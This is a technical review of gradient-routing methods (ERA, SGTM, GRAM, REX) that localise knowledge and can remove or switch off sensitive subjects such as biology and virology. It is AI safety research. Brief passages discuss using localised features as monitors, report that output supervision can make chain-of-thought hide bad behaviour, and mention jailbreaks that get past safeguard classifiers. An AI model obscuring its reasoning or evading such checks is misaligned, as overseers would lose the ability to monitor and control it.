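The residual stream is a language model's internal representation, and its individual dimensions usually have no meaning that a person can recognise. Cloud and colleagues tried to give one dimension a meaning in advance. They trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on about 5.9 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Wherever the next token was *California* with a space before it, they blocked the gradient at the outputs of layers 6 to 18 for every dimension except dimension 0. For all other tokens, they left the gradient unchanged.

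They then measured which tokens had become associated with dimension 0. At its output, a language model holds one vector Uᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary, and it scores the token by multiplying that vector with the final residual stream. The cosine similarity between Uᵢ and dimension 0 is

Uᵢ,₀ / ‖Uᵢ‖

where Uᵢ,₀ is the vector's entry in dimension 0 and ‖Uᵢ‖ is its length. In this model the California feature took the negative direction, so the most negative values mark the closest tokens.

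The closest token was *California*, followed by *California* without the leading space, *Californ*, *Oregon*, *Colorado*, *Texas*, *Florida*, *Arizona*, *Sacramento* and *Los*. The masks applied only to the first token. The 300 closest tokens also included *Berkeley*, *Yosemite*, *Schwarzenegger* and *almonds*. Cloud and colleagues attribute the related tokens to absorption. Another explanation is that words with similar uses tend to have similar output vectors in any language model, so *Oregon* might move towards dimension 0 with *California* for that reason alone. Cloud and colleagues report no comparison with an unrouted model that would separate the two explanations.

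The list also includes many tokens with little or no connection to California, such as *Kenya*, *Kerala*, *timeout*, *parsed* and *villain*. It ranks the tokens but omits their similarity values, so it doesn't show how quickly similarity declines.

The feature also affects what the model writes. Activation steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. Usually this vector has a value for every dimension, and researchers have to derive it from a trained model. Cloud and colleagues instead added one number, −30, to dimension 0 after layer 10. They generated five samples of 150 tokens with this change and five without it, all from an empty prompt.

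None of the five unsteered samples mentioned California, but four of the five steered samples did, with passages on wine, farming and state education budgets. The fifth was about the nervous system. The steered text was often repetitive or confused, and one sample called California wine "the third largest industry in Florida." The unsteered samples were not very coherent either, so the small model accounts for some of this. With only ten samples and one steering strength, the test shows that dimension 0 influences the topic, but not how reliably or how this method compares with an ordinary steering vector.

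### What a known location adds to interpretability

Interpretability researchers usually look for meaningful features after a model has been trained. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each of the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

Knowing a feature's location in advance is more useful when ordinary networks are hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. This weakens the case for routing features to neurons just to make them easier to interpret. But the result concerns MLP neurons, while the California experiment used a dimension of the residual stream. Researchers also still have to work out what each unrouted neuron does.

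Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing many tokens to many neurons could in principle make a whole network transparent, but they suspect that a simple attempt to give many concepts their own places would raise the training loss considerably. The hand-picked examples do not test this. *California* is easy to label because it is a single common word, but a concept such as deception has no token to route.

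### Keeping other concepts out of the same place

Since 2024, researchers have used gradient masks mainly to remove and isolate capabilities. Some related work on interpretable representations shares gradient routing's aim but uses a different mechanism. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which cites gradient routing as an inspiration, keeps only the strongest activations in each layer during the forward pass, so activation strength rather than a label determines which units take part.

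In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose where to place features in advance, but they used extra loss terms instead of gradient masks. The research agenda *Selective modularity* defines mechanistic supervision as leaving the training loss unchanged, so their method falls outside that definition.

They trained small autoencoders to reconstruct colours from an encoding of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1. To place red on the first dimension, they added a penalty for the few examples labelled as red:

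1 − ẑ · v

Here ẑ is the encoding and v is the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), so the penalty is zero when the encoding points exactly along the first dimension. Another term spread the encodings apart. On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples had a red label, yet red was encoded in the intended place in all 60 training runs.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the placement in two ways on the most selective of the best models. When they removed the red component from the activations, the squared error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, while lime, cyan and purple were unaffected. When they set the weights of the first dimension to zero, the error rose by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, so attracting red to the dimension had not kept other colours from using it.

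In a five-dimensional version, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that pushed all colours away from the first dimension, while only red was also pulled towards it. Zeroing the weights then removed red without measurable harm to cyan. However, training was more complicated, and the selectivity of the removal varied more between runs. All these results come from tiny networks and a domain where similarity is easy to define. Fraser and Wielopolski note that in a transformer, information might bypass the anchored dimension through the residual connections.

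The California model has no equivalent of these repelling terms. Its masks limit which parts of the network learn from predicting *California*, but dimension 0 can still learn from other tokens. This may explain some of the unrelated words near that dimension. In the digit experiment, the L1 penalty helped reserve each half for its own digits.

### Using a placed feature as a monitor

Cloud and colleagues propose that an overseer could watch a module with a known function and treat strong activation as a sign that the model is using the corresponding capability. The overseer could then restrict that capability to certain users. None of their experiments measured how often this sign would be correct.

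A feature that can steer the model may still be unreliable for monitoring it. Adding a number to dimension 0 shows that the dimension can cause text about California, but the model might produce such text through other dimensions while dimension 0 is inactive. Dimension 0 could also respond to unrelated text. And because the training signal concerned writing the word *California*, the dimension may not respond when the model only reads about the state.

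*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that would suit this case. At each block, a simple classifier tries to detect the concept from a single number, which is how far the activation at the prompt's last token points along a steering direction. Across 11 tasks, ReFT, a fine-tuning method that adjusts activations, steered the models well, but the directions it learned were unreliable monitors. Another method of finding directions gave both good steering and reliable detection. Running this test on dimension 0, with prompts about California and about other places, would show whether routing produces a usable monitor.

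Researchers have also changed gradients to protect people's ability to monitor the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding safe-looking answers can make this reasoning less likely to reveal bad behaviour. It proposes either using separate models to write the reasoning and the answer, or dropping the part of the gradient that rewards reasoning for leading to safe-looking answers.

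## Removing one body of knowledge from a language model

Deleting knowledge is a harder test of localisation than steering. Deleting the region where the knowledge was placed works only if no other part of the network holds a copy, and the rest of the network must keep working afterwards. A feature placed in a chosen region can steer the model even if there are copies elsewhere.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

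Cloud and colleagues call their removal procedure Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds neurons with random starting weights to the MLPs of several layers, the target layers.
2. The network trains from scratch on all the text. When it predicts a token chosen for routing, masks weaken, block or reverse the learning signal to the original neurons in the target layers, while the new neurons learn as usual.
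3. The developer deletes the new neurons and fine-tunes the remaining network for a few steps on retain data.

In the 2024 experiment, Cloud and colleagues used very little fine-tuning to repair the disruption that deletion causes. They trained on 64 retain stories and kept the version with the lowest loss on those stories, which usually appeared within two steps.

### Children's stories without forests

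The test of ERA used an eight-layer transformer with 28 million parameters and 400,000 short children's stories written by a language model. The forget data were all stories containing any of the words *tree*, *forest* or *woodland*, singular or plural, which made up 20% of the total. In one, a storm breaks a cherry tree and a kind man repairs it with wood and a rope.

Cloud and colleagues compared ERA with three other methods, training at least five networks for each. For data filtering, they trained a new network from scratch on the other 80% of the stories. For RMU, they took a network trained on all the stories and updated the output weights of its first six MLPs for 500 steps. For DEMix, they gave every layer one MLP for forest stories and another for all other stories, then deleted the forest MLPs after training. They measured how much each method raised the loss on new forest stories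 and how well the resulting network predicted the other stories.

With every forest story labelled, all four methods raised the forest loss, and RMU raised it most. A network trained without forest stories can still predict most of the words in one, so with perfect labels the filtered network's loss is the target for the other methods. RMU exceeded that target by corrupting the network's activations, and most of the effect disappeared after retraining on 64 forest stories.

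ERA also made the network worse at the stories it was supposed to keep. This damage grew with the amount of data routed, so it was greatest when all the forest stories had labels. To check whether routing caused the removal, Cloud and colleagues trained a control network with the same added neurons, deletion and fine-tuning, but no masks. Deleting the neurons had almost no effect on the control, so the masks must have caused both the removal and the damage.

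Sample stories from networks trained on four times as much text illustrate this damage. When prompted to continue a story about a big oak tree, a network trained only on retain stories wrote fluently but treated the tree as a person. In one version he is called Bob and goes to a store for thread. The ERA network wrote broken sentences, one of which still had squirrels on a branch. Its stories about a girl named Lily were mostly coherent but had gaps, such as a toy found "under a big, and the boy was very happy." Two samples per prompt are only anecdotal evidence, but the first network seems to lack the concept of a tree and write fluently without it, whereas the ERA network seems to omit the word where it belongs.

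This cost led to parameter-gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues use in SGTM.

### Biology articles on Wikipedia

SGTM reserves part of the existing network instead of adding neurons as ERA does. In the Wikipedia model, this part consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each of the 16 blocks. In total, it holds about 4.2 million of the model's 254 million parameters, or 1.7%.

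Training then alternates between three kinds of step, depending on the article:

| Text | Share of tokens | Parameters that run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | 3.7% | All | Forget |
| A random tenth of the other articles | About 10% | Retain | Retain |
| The remaining articles | About 87% | All | All |

SGTM trains the network in the ordinary way on most of the text. It has no repair step like ERA's, because the random tenth has already trained the network to work without the forget parameters.

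The dataset contained 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and Shilov and colleagues labelled each article with only its highest-scoring topic. An article on an infectious disease might therefore count as medicine even if half of it explains how a bacterium reproduces. The experiment adds no artificial labelling errors because sorting whole articles by a single topic already leaves biology in the data labelled as retain data.

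Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which are the most likely to contain biology. The baseline was a model trained on unfiltered data. All models trained for the same number of steps, and the reported losses are averages over three runs.

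They measured loss on held-out articles in three areas: biology, the three neighbouring sciences, and general knowledge, which covered culture, geography, and history and society. None of these test sets included physics, mathematics or computing, so the results do not show how removing biology affects those subjects.

A model that has learned little of anything will also predict biology badly. To separate removal from general weakness, Shilov and colleagues recorded both losses at regular intervals during training and compared the models at points where they did equally well on the retain text. SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter at the same level of general knowledge, and also at the same level of knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military and warfare articles as the forget data, and history, biography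 and transportation as the neighbouring topics.

However, a developer with a fixed budget gets the model at the end of training, when SGTM compares less favourably. It had the highest biology loss, but both filtered models had better general knowledge.

### Turning a loss into a compute penalty

Raw losses are hard to interpret because the same reduction in loss takes more training as a model gets better. Reducing the loss from 3 to 2, for example, takes far more training than reducing it from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted each final loss into the amount of computation that ordinary training would need to reach it.

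They trained unfiltered models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters, increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size. They estimated the computation C of each run as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted a curve to the losses ℓ for each test set:

ℓ = α · C^(−β)

Here α and β are constants that the fit determines. Suppose that the baseline has loss ℓ₀ after computation C₀. If another model ends with loss ℓ, the curve gives the computation C at which ordinary training would have reached the same loss. The compute penalty is the missing share:

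penalty = 1 − C/C₀ = 1 − (ℓ₀/ℓ)^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β turns small differences in loss into large differences in computation. If β were 0.1, for example, the penalty would be more than 9% for a loss 1% above the baseline's and 95% for a loss 35% above it.

These were the penalties at the end of training:

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
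| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

For biology, a higher penalty is better. SGTM predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation, compared with 5% for the weak filter and 4% for the strict one, so small differences between the penalties correspond to large relative differences in computation. SGTM's figure is less certain than the others because the smallest model used to fit the curve took about 1.8% of the largest model's computation, which puts a 99% penalty just outside the range that Shilov and colleagues measured.

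The strict filter removed three more subjects than the weak filter, yet its biology penalty was only one point higher. This suggests that those subjects did not hold most of the biology that the labels missed. SGTM may have reached 99% by keeping the retain parameters from learning biology scattered through the rest of Wikipedia, which is how Shilov and colleagues interpret the result. Its masks may also have had an effect that removing data alone would not. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology, the SGTM model's loss at first fell faster than that of a filtered model with equal general knowledge, which they take to mean that some of the removal was superficial.

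The network had also never learned biology well, since its penalty on biology was already 85% before anyone deleted the forget parameters. When only a small reserved region learns from the labelled articles, it evidently learns much less than a whole network would.

### Why filtering can score below zero

A negative penalty means a model did better than the baseline. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the baseline, so other text replaced every biology article that was filtered out. The strict filter replaced more articles than the weak filter, and its model gained more on general knowledge.

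The extra text may not explain the whole gain. Removing 3.7% of the tokens leaves room for only about 4% more of everything else, but the model trained with the weak filter did as well on general knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 10% more computation. The network may also have benefited from not using any of its capacity on biology. Or part of the difference may be noise, since a 10% change in computation corresponds to a very small change in loss.

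Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's general-knowledge penalty as 5% in the main results and the detailed breakdown, but as 6% in the introduction and the discussion of trade-offs. Both figures compare SGTM with the baseline, so they understate the loss in general knowledge from choosing SGTM over filtering. Compared with the weak filter's result, SGTM did as well as a model with about 14% less computation.

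Much of the 5% might arise because SGTM's retain parameters never learn from the ordinary English, names and dates in the biology articles. Filtering also loses this material, but replaces it with other articles.

### Knowledge that overlaps with biology

One objection is that some of SGTM's 38% penalty on neighbouring sciences may be unavoidable with any method, because medicine depends on biology.

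Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm other capabilities entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing plausibly allows a better trade-off. They compare routing with filtering out texts about biological weapons. If the filter is narrow, the model may still learn enough from general biology to be dangerous, but a filter broad enough to prevent this makes the model useless for biology. Routing could in principle isolate a smaller set of abilities than a broad filter would remove. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the later work on GRAM, goes further and allows that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate them cleanly.

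The Wikipedia results support the limited claim. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and kept much more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. The weak filter kept even more of that knowledge, but it removed less biology than SGTM when the two were compared at the same level of knowledge of those sciences.

The avoidable share of the 38% is harder to determine. The weak filter removed no articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment, but still had a 7% penalty on them. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the missing biology and expect a perfect filter to show a larger effect. Medical articles also contain passages of biology, and successfully removing biology from a model should make it worse at predicting those passages. The 38% therefore combines intended removal, unavoidable loss of related knowledge and accidental damage. Testing the model on medical text that requires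 no biology, such as accounts of how hospitals are run, would help isolate the accidental damage.

### Which masks work best

Shilov and colleagues also used the Wikipedia task to compare SGTM with four other masking methods. Each method reserved one head and 64 neurons in every block it masked.

The 2024 method of masking activation gradients did worst. By the end of training, its losses on both biology and the retain text were roughly what the weak filter's had been 20% of the way through training. For a given level of other knowledge, it removed about as much biology as the weak filter but needed about five times the computation. Turning off the retain parameters during the forward pass on biology articles gave a similar trade-off and was also less efficient than the weak filter, but by a smaller margin.

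The other two variants were looser forms of SGTM. One let biology articles change the output matrices of the attention layers and MLPs. The other also let them change all the attention heads, so it protected only the MLPs' input weights. Both ended with lower retain losses than full SGTM, but for any given retain loss they removed less biology knowledge than SGTM or either filter, so filtering the data would have worked better.

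This comparison supports strict masking, although using the same settings for every variant may have favoured some over others. The 2024 method in particular is sensitive to its settings, and Cloud and colleagues had used it with single tokens instead of whole articles. It did better in their own test than this comparison might suggest. But SGTM also outperformed it on data other than Wikipedia. In a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the forget data, SGTM had a lower English loss and a higher Spanish loss than the 2024 method at every labelling rate that Shilov and colleagues tried.

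### Checking that a high loss means missing knowledge

A high biology loss can overstate how much knowledge was removed. Loss is −log p, so it grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. If deletion left a model giving the word *enzyme* a probability of one in a billion in every context, the loss on that word would be about 20.7. If the probability were one in ten thousand in every context, the loss would be about 9.2. The second model would be no better at predicting where the word appears, but would have a more reasonable estimate of how common it is.

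To remove this effect, Shilov and colleagues calibrated the models before measuring their losses. Just before a language model turns its scores, called logits, into probabilities, they added one adjustable number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They then trained only these numbers to minimise

ℓ_forget + 100 · ℓ_retain

The adjustment for a token is the same in every sentence, so it can make *enzyme* more likely overall but can't help the model predict which sentences need the word. The weight of 100 stops the calibration from improving biology predictions by making all other predictions worse. Shilov and colleagues used biology text to calibrate every model, including the filtered ones, so the comparison was fair. All the Wikipedia losses used to compute the penalties include this calibration.

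An average loss can also mislead, because a few catastrophic failures would make it high even if the model predicted most biology words well. Shilov and colleagues therefore examined the distribution of losses on individual tokens in the biology test articles. Compared with filtering, SGTM moved many tokens to moderately higher losses and did not produce a long tail of extreme values. This is good evidence that the model got worse at biology text broadly. It does not show which biological facts the model lost, because a token can become harder to predict for many reasons.

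### Loss as a stand-in for dangerous capability

A developer wants to know whether a model can help someone do harm, but even with both checks, loss only measures how well the model predicts encyclopedia text. Loss is averaged over a whole biology article, so the few sentences that matter for a weapon get no extra weight. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not reflect performance on real tasks. Their models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that tests hazardous knowledge. They also note that biology's share of Wikipedia probably exceeds the share of dangerous material in real training data, and that frontier models might learn a capability from the few examples that a filter misses. The filters' biology penalties of 95% and 96% may therefore make filtering look safer than it would be in practice.

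Experiments with larger models have addressed only part of this objection. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models of up to 5 billion parameters, and general performance stayed close to that of ordinarily trained models. But they too converted losses into equivalent computation, and Anthropic lists the lack of tests on real tasks as a limitation.

Data filtering provides better evidence that removing knowledge during pretraining affects capability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guess baseline, while useful capabilities remained. This result does not show that gradient routing would work as well.

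*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy after using gradient masks similar to SGTM's. Its method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), starts from a trained mixture-of-experts model, in which each block contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX finds the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text, and adds copies of them to the model. It also scales down the originals to weaken the hazardous knowledge they hold. Setting the originals to zero would severely damage general ability, which suggests that they hold general knowledge as well.

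The model then trains on both kinds of text while its attention layers stay frozen. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the routers. The new experts are unavailable on general text, so the original experts must process it alone. Extra loss terms encourage the routers to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text to the original ones. Finally, Jin and colleagues delete the new experts and lightly apply RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge left in the original experts and the frozen layers.

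On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, changed by less than 3 points. After the RMU step, the model answered 32.4% of the biology questions correctly. The original model answered 83.2% correctly, and guessing among four answers would give 25%.

These results make it less likely that removal by routing is only an artifact of measuring loss in small models. They are weaker evidence about SGTM itself, because REX moves knowledge that a model already has and needs RMU to complete the removal. The small change in MMLU also does not rule out entanglement, since an average over many subjects could hide a large loss in the few closest to biology. WMDP tests whether a model can choose the right answer from a list, which is easier than guiding someone through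 laboratory work.

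## One model with several capabilities that can be switched off

Deleting a capability before release takes it away from everyone, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. Roland and colleagues call a model's set of capabilities its capability profile. Access control means giving each group of users the profile that suits them.

Four sensitive subjects, each either allowed or withheld, give 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. A developer using data filtering would have to train 16 models to offer them all, and Anthropic considers training even two versions of a frontier model prohibitively expensive.

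Model branching costs less because it needs only one long training run. The developer trains a base model on general text, then fine-tunes a separate copy on each sensitive subject. Each copy still takes up its own hardware, even if few people use it. The developer can avoid this by fine-tuning small LoRA adapters that share one base model instead of full copies.

### One set of weights behind different safeguards

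Anthropic currently controls access to some capabilities without changing what the model knows. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other high-risk fields. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Life scientists can apply through a verification programme, and Anthropic plans to lift some cybersecurity safeguards through a similar one.

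The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Such safeguards need no extra pretraining, and the developer can adjust them after release. But classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's to keep blocking some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin. When Anthropic published the system card, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but the model still has the capability, and anyone who finds such a jailbreak could use it.

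### The full model must also be good at the sensitive subject

The quality of the model's biology knowledge is important for access control, because vetted users receive the model with its forget parameters still in place. It does not matter to a developer who only wants to remove that knowledge.

SGTM produces both versions in one training run, but with its usual settings, the Wikipedia model given to vetted users would have an 85% compute penalty on biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried looser masks. In their most permissive setup, biology articles could also update the token embeddings and the MLPs' down-projections. They also reserved 256 neurons per block for biology instead of 64, and used more of the general-knowledge articles to train the network without its forget parameters.

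The penalty on biology before ablation fell to 30%. The full model was almost as good as an ordinary one on the neighbouring sciences, with a penalty of 3%, and slightly better on general knowledge. After ablation, the biology penalty was 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter and 99% for SGTM with strict masks. Because Shilov and colleagues changed several settings together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the masks and how much from the larger region.

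### GRAM's modules and training rules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) makes this compromise adjustable and extends it to several subjects. It starts with an ordinary transformer and adds a small MLP to every block for each sensitive subject. These small MLPs are the auxiliary modules, and the block's main MLP is the core MLP. All of them read the same incoming vector h, and the block adds up their outputs:

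output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. To serve a version without virology, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0 in every block.

An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues called the method a gradient-routed mixture of experts. But unlike a typical mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router. Its modules are selected by label during training and by the developer afterwards.

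The core parameters, which run for every user, are the embeddings, attention layers, normalisation layers and core MLPs. Roland and colleagues call general text core data and text on the sensitive subjects auxiliary data. Whether the model should retain or forget an auxiliary subject depends on the user. Virology papers, for example, are retain data for the vaccine laboratory's version and forget data for the public one.

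Each training batch follows one of four rules, with a separate optimiser for each group of parameters:

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Core data, module not drawn | Core | Core |
| Core data, module drawn | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology, core update drawn | Core and virology module | Both |
| Virology, no core update | Core and virology module | Virology module |

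Three settings control how often each rule applies:

- The auxiliary factor sets how often training uses a sensitive subject. With a factor of 3, virology batches come up three times as often as their share of the data would imply, and core batches become rarer to keep the total computation the same.
- The auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch on a sensitive subject also updates the core.
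- The core robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen module runs and learns on a core batch.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure capability with a compute ratio, which resembles the compute penalty used for SGTM. Their reference is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They record its loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fit a curve:

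L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. Turning the curve around gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model reached a given loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

If the model being tested has loss ℓ and the ordinary model finished with loss ℓ₀, the compute ratio is s(ℓ)/s(ℓ₀).

Suppose that s₀ is 0, α is 0.1, and the ordinary model finishes training with a loss of 3.0 on virology papers. The ratio then simplifies to (3.0/ℓ)¹⁰. A model with a loss of 3.1 gets a ratio of 0.72, so it predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 72% of its training. A loss of 3.3 gives 0.39. A loss of 2.95 gives 1.18, because the curve continues past the end of the ordinary model's training.

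Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for allowed subjects and 0 for withheld ones. A more realistic target for withheld subjects is the filtered model's ratio, just as the filtered model's loss was the more realistic target in the forest-story experiment.

### Children's stories with removable topics

The smallest GRAM experiment used Simple Stories, a set of about 2 million children's stories written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made the first four topics in alphabetical order auxiliary: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained an eight-layer GRAM model of about 26 million parameters and tested it in five configurations, with all modules off and with each of the four modules on alone. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one for each configuration.

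| Method | Core stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Branching, all weights fine-tuned | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Branching with LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are within the reported margins of error. The branched models did worse on core stories, probably because they split one training budget between the base model and its branches. Some of their lower scores on removed topics may be due to this general weakness. DEMix did badly on everything because its separate experts had too little text to learn from.

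Switching off a module changes the stories the model writes. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside. The GRAM model continued with a small glowing alien in his yard when its alien module was on, and with tiny silver robots working in the fields when it was off. The model trained without alien stories also wrote about a robot.

Roland and colleagues then increased the number of auxiliary topics from 4 to 20, while keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. The ratio stayed at roughly 0.88 for core stories and between 0.89 and 0.91 for retained topics. For removed topics it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74, rising somewhat as the number of topics grew. They expected this rise because each module had less text to learn from. A developer adding a new sensitive topic would usually add new data for it, so this rise may not occur in practice.

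### Why removal works when the core also learns

In the larger experiments, Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.5, so half of the virology batches updated parameters that no one would delete. The virology module was running during those updates and learning from the same errors, so they did not necessarily defeat the purpose of GRAM.

A simple example shows how this limits what the core learns. Suppose the core and the module each add one number to a prediction. Both numbers start at 0, and their sum should be 1. Each update moves a number by the same small fraction of the remaining error. The module updates on every virology batch and the core on half of them. When the error is gone, the module contributes about two thirds and the core one third. Deleting the module then leaves a prediction of about 0.33, whereas a core trained alone would have reached 1.

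A real network will not divide the work this neatly, because the core MLP is ten times as wide as a module and the attention layers learn too. But the core trains mostly on general text, usually with every module off, which probably moves its weights back towards features that are useful without virology.

The results on Simple Stories fit this explanation. These are the compute ratios at the two extremes of auxiliary spread, with core robustness at 0.5:

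| Auxiliary spread | Core stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

At a spread of 1, auxiliary batches always update the core, so no mask protects it. Switching off the modules still lowers performance on their topics, so the modules did learn some of the knowledge, but much more of it remains after switching them off than at a spread of 0. A low spread worsens performance for authorised users, whose topics scored only 0.88. SGTM's strict masks caused the same kind of loss on a larger scale.

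Core robustness is meant to prevent modules that never run on general text in training from hurting the model's performance on it when the developer switches them on. With core robustness at 0, the model scored 0.98 on core stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one module on. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, the core never trained alone on core stories, and its score without modules fell to 0.79.

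Raising this setting also makes the modules spend more time on general text. As the setting rose over its full range, the ratio on retained topics fell from 1.05 to 0.92. Roland and colleagues recommend an auxiliary spread between 0.3 and 0.5 and a core robustness between 0.2 and 0.5.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and about 16 billion tokens of core data, drawn from educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. The auxiliary data were 160 million tokens, split equally into four sets. Three were research papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and the fourth was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

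Research papers have a distinctive layout, with citations, section headings and mathematical notation. A module trained on virology papers might lower the loss simply by learning this layout. Roland and colleagues therefore included general papers, converted to text in the same way, in the core data so that the core would learn the layout too.

Each auxiliary module had 640 neurons per block, compared with 6,400 in the core MLP, and added 49.2 million parameters. The four modules together made the model about a quarter larger, and Roland and colleagues shortened training slightly to offset the extra computation. The auxiliary factor was 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other subjects, and core robustness was 0.2.

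GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, both on core data and on retained and removed subjects. With its virology module on, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on that subject, so it was nearly as good as an ordinary model trained on everything.

For the five profiles in this comparison, the methods had different costs:

| Method | Training cost compared with one ordinary model | What the developer must serve |
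|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 times | Five models |
| Branching, all weights fine-tuned | Equal | Five models |
| Branching with LoRA | Equal | One model and four adapters |
| GRAM | Equal | One model with four modules |

Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict when a module was off. In a sentence about how a herpes virus lies dormant, the loss rose mainly on specialist words such as *latency* and *viral* and hardly changed on function words. They chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, so this is weaker evidence than the averages over whole test sets.

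A module can be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number t between 0 and 1 and found that the compute ratio on its subject rose steadily with t, while the ratio on core data stayed at about 1. A developer could use this to give some users partial access. But a score on research papers does not show which questions a model could answer with its virology module set to t = 0.5, so the developer would find it hard to know how much access a given value of t provides.

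### How GRAM compares with LoRA branches

Branching with LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter experiment. Its base model never trains on the sensitive subjects, which is a simpler guarantee than GRAM offers. LoRA's performance somewhat weakens Roland and colleagues' concern that adapters may be too small to learn a capability at the scale of pretraining. But they think their set-up favoured LoRA because each adapter had little text to learn, and they expect LoRA's limits to show with larger datasets or longer fine-tuning.

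GRAM and the LoRA version differed most clearly when users needed several capabilities together. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same whether the virology module ran alone or with the other three. The LoRA version did worse on every subject when all four adapters were active. Combining modules freely matters because it lets a developer get all 16 profiles from one training run. Roland and colleagues found GRAM's result surprising, since they never trained the model with all its modules on, and they do not have a clear explanation for it.

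The architecture of the added modules seems to make little difference. In models of 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM from LoRA adapters and branched models from small MLPs. GRAM behaved similarly with adapters and with MLPs, and so did the branched models. So the way GRAM composes modules probably comes from training everything together.

GRAM also tolerates missing labels better than branching, which treats unlabelled virology as general text and trains the base model on it.

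### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is close to the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of computation. Auxiliary data stayed at 1% of the core data. At each size, they compared GRAM, LoRA branches and filtering in one configuration that kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

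GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every model size. Core performance stayed near that of an ordinary model, while the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. For example, large models without cybersecurity training were further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject than small models were.

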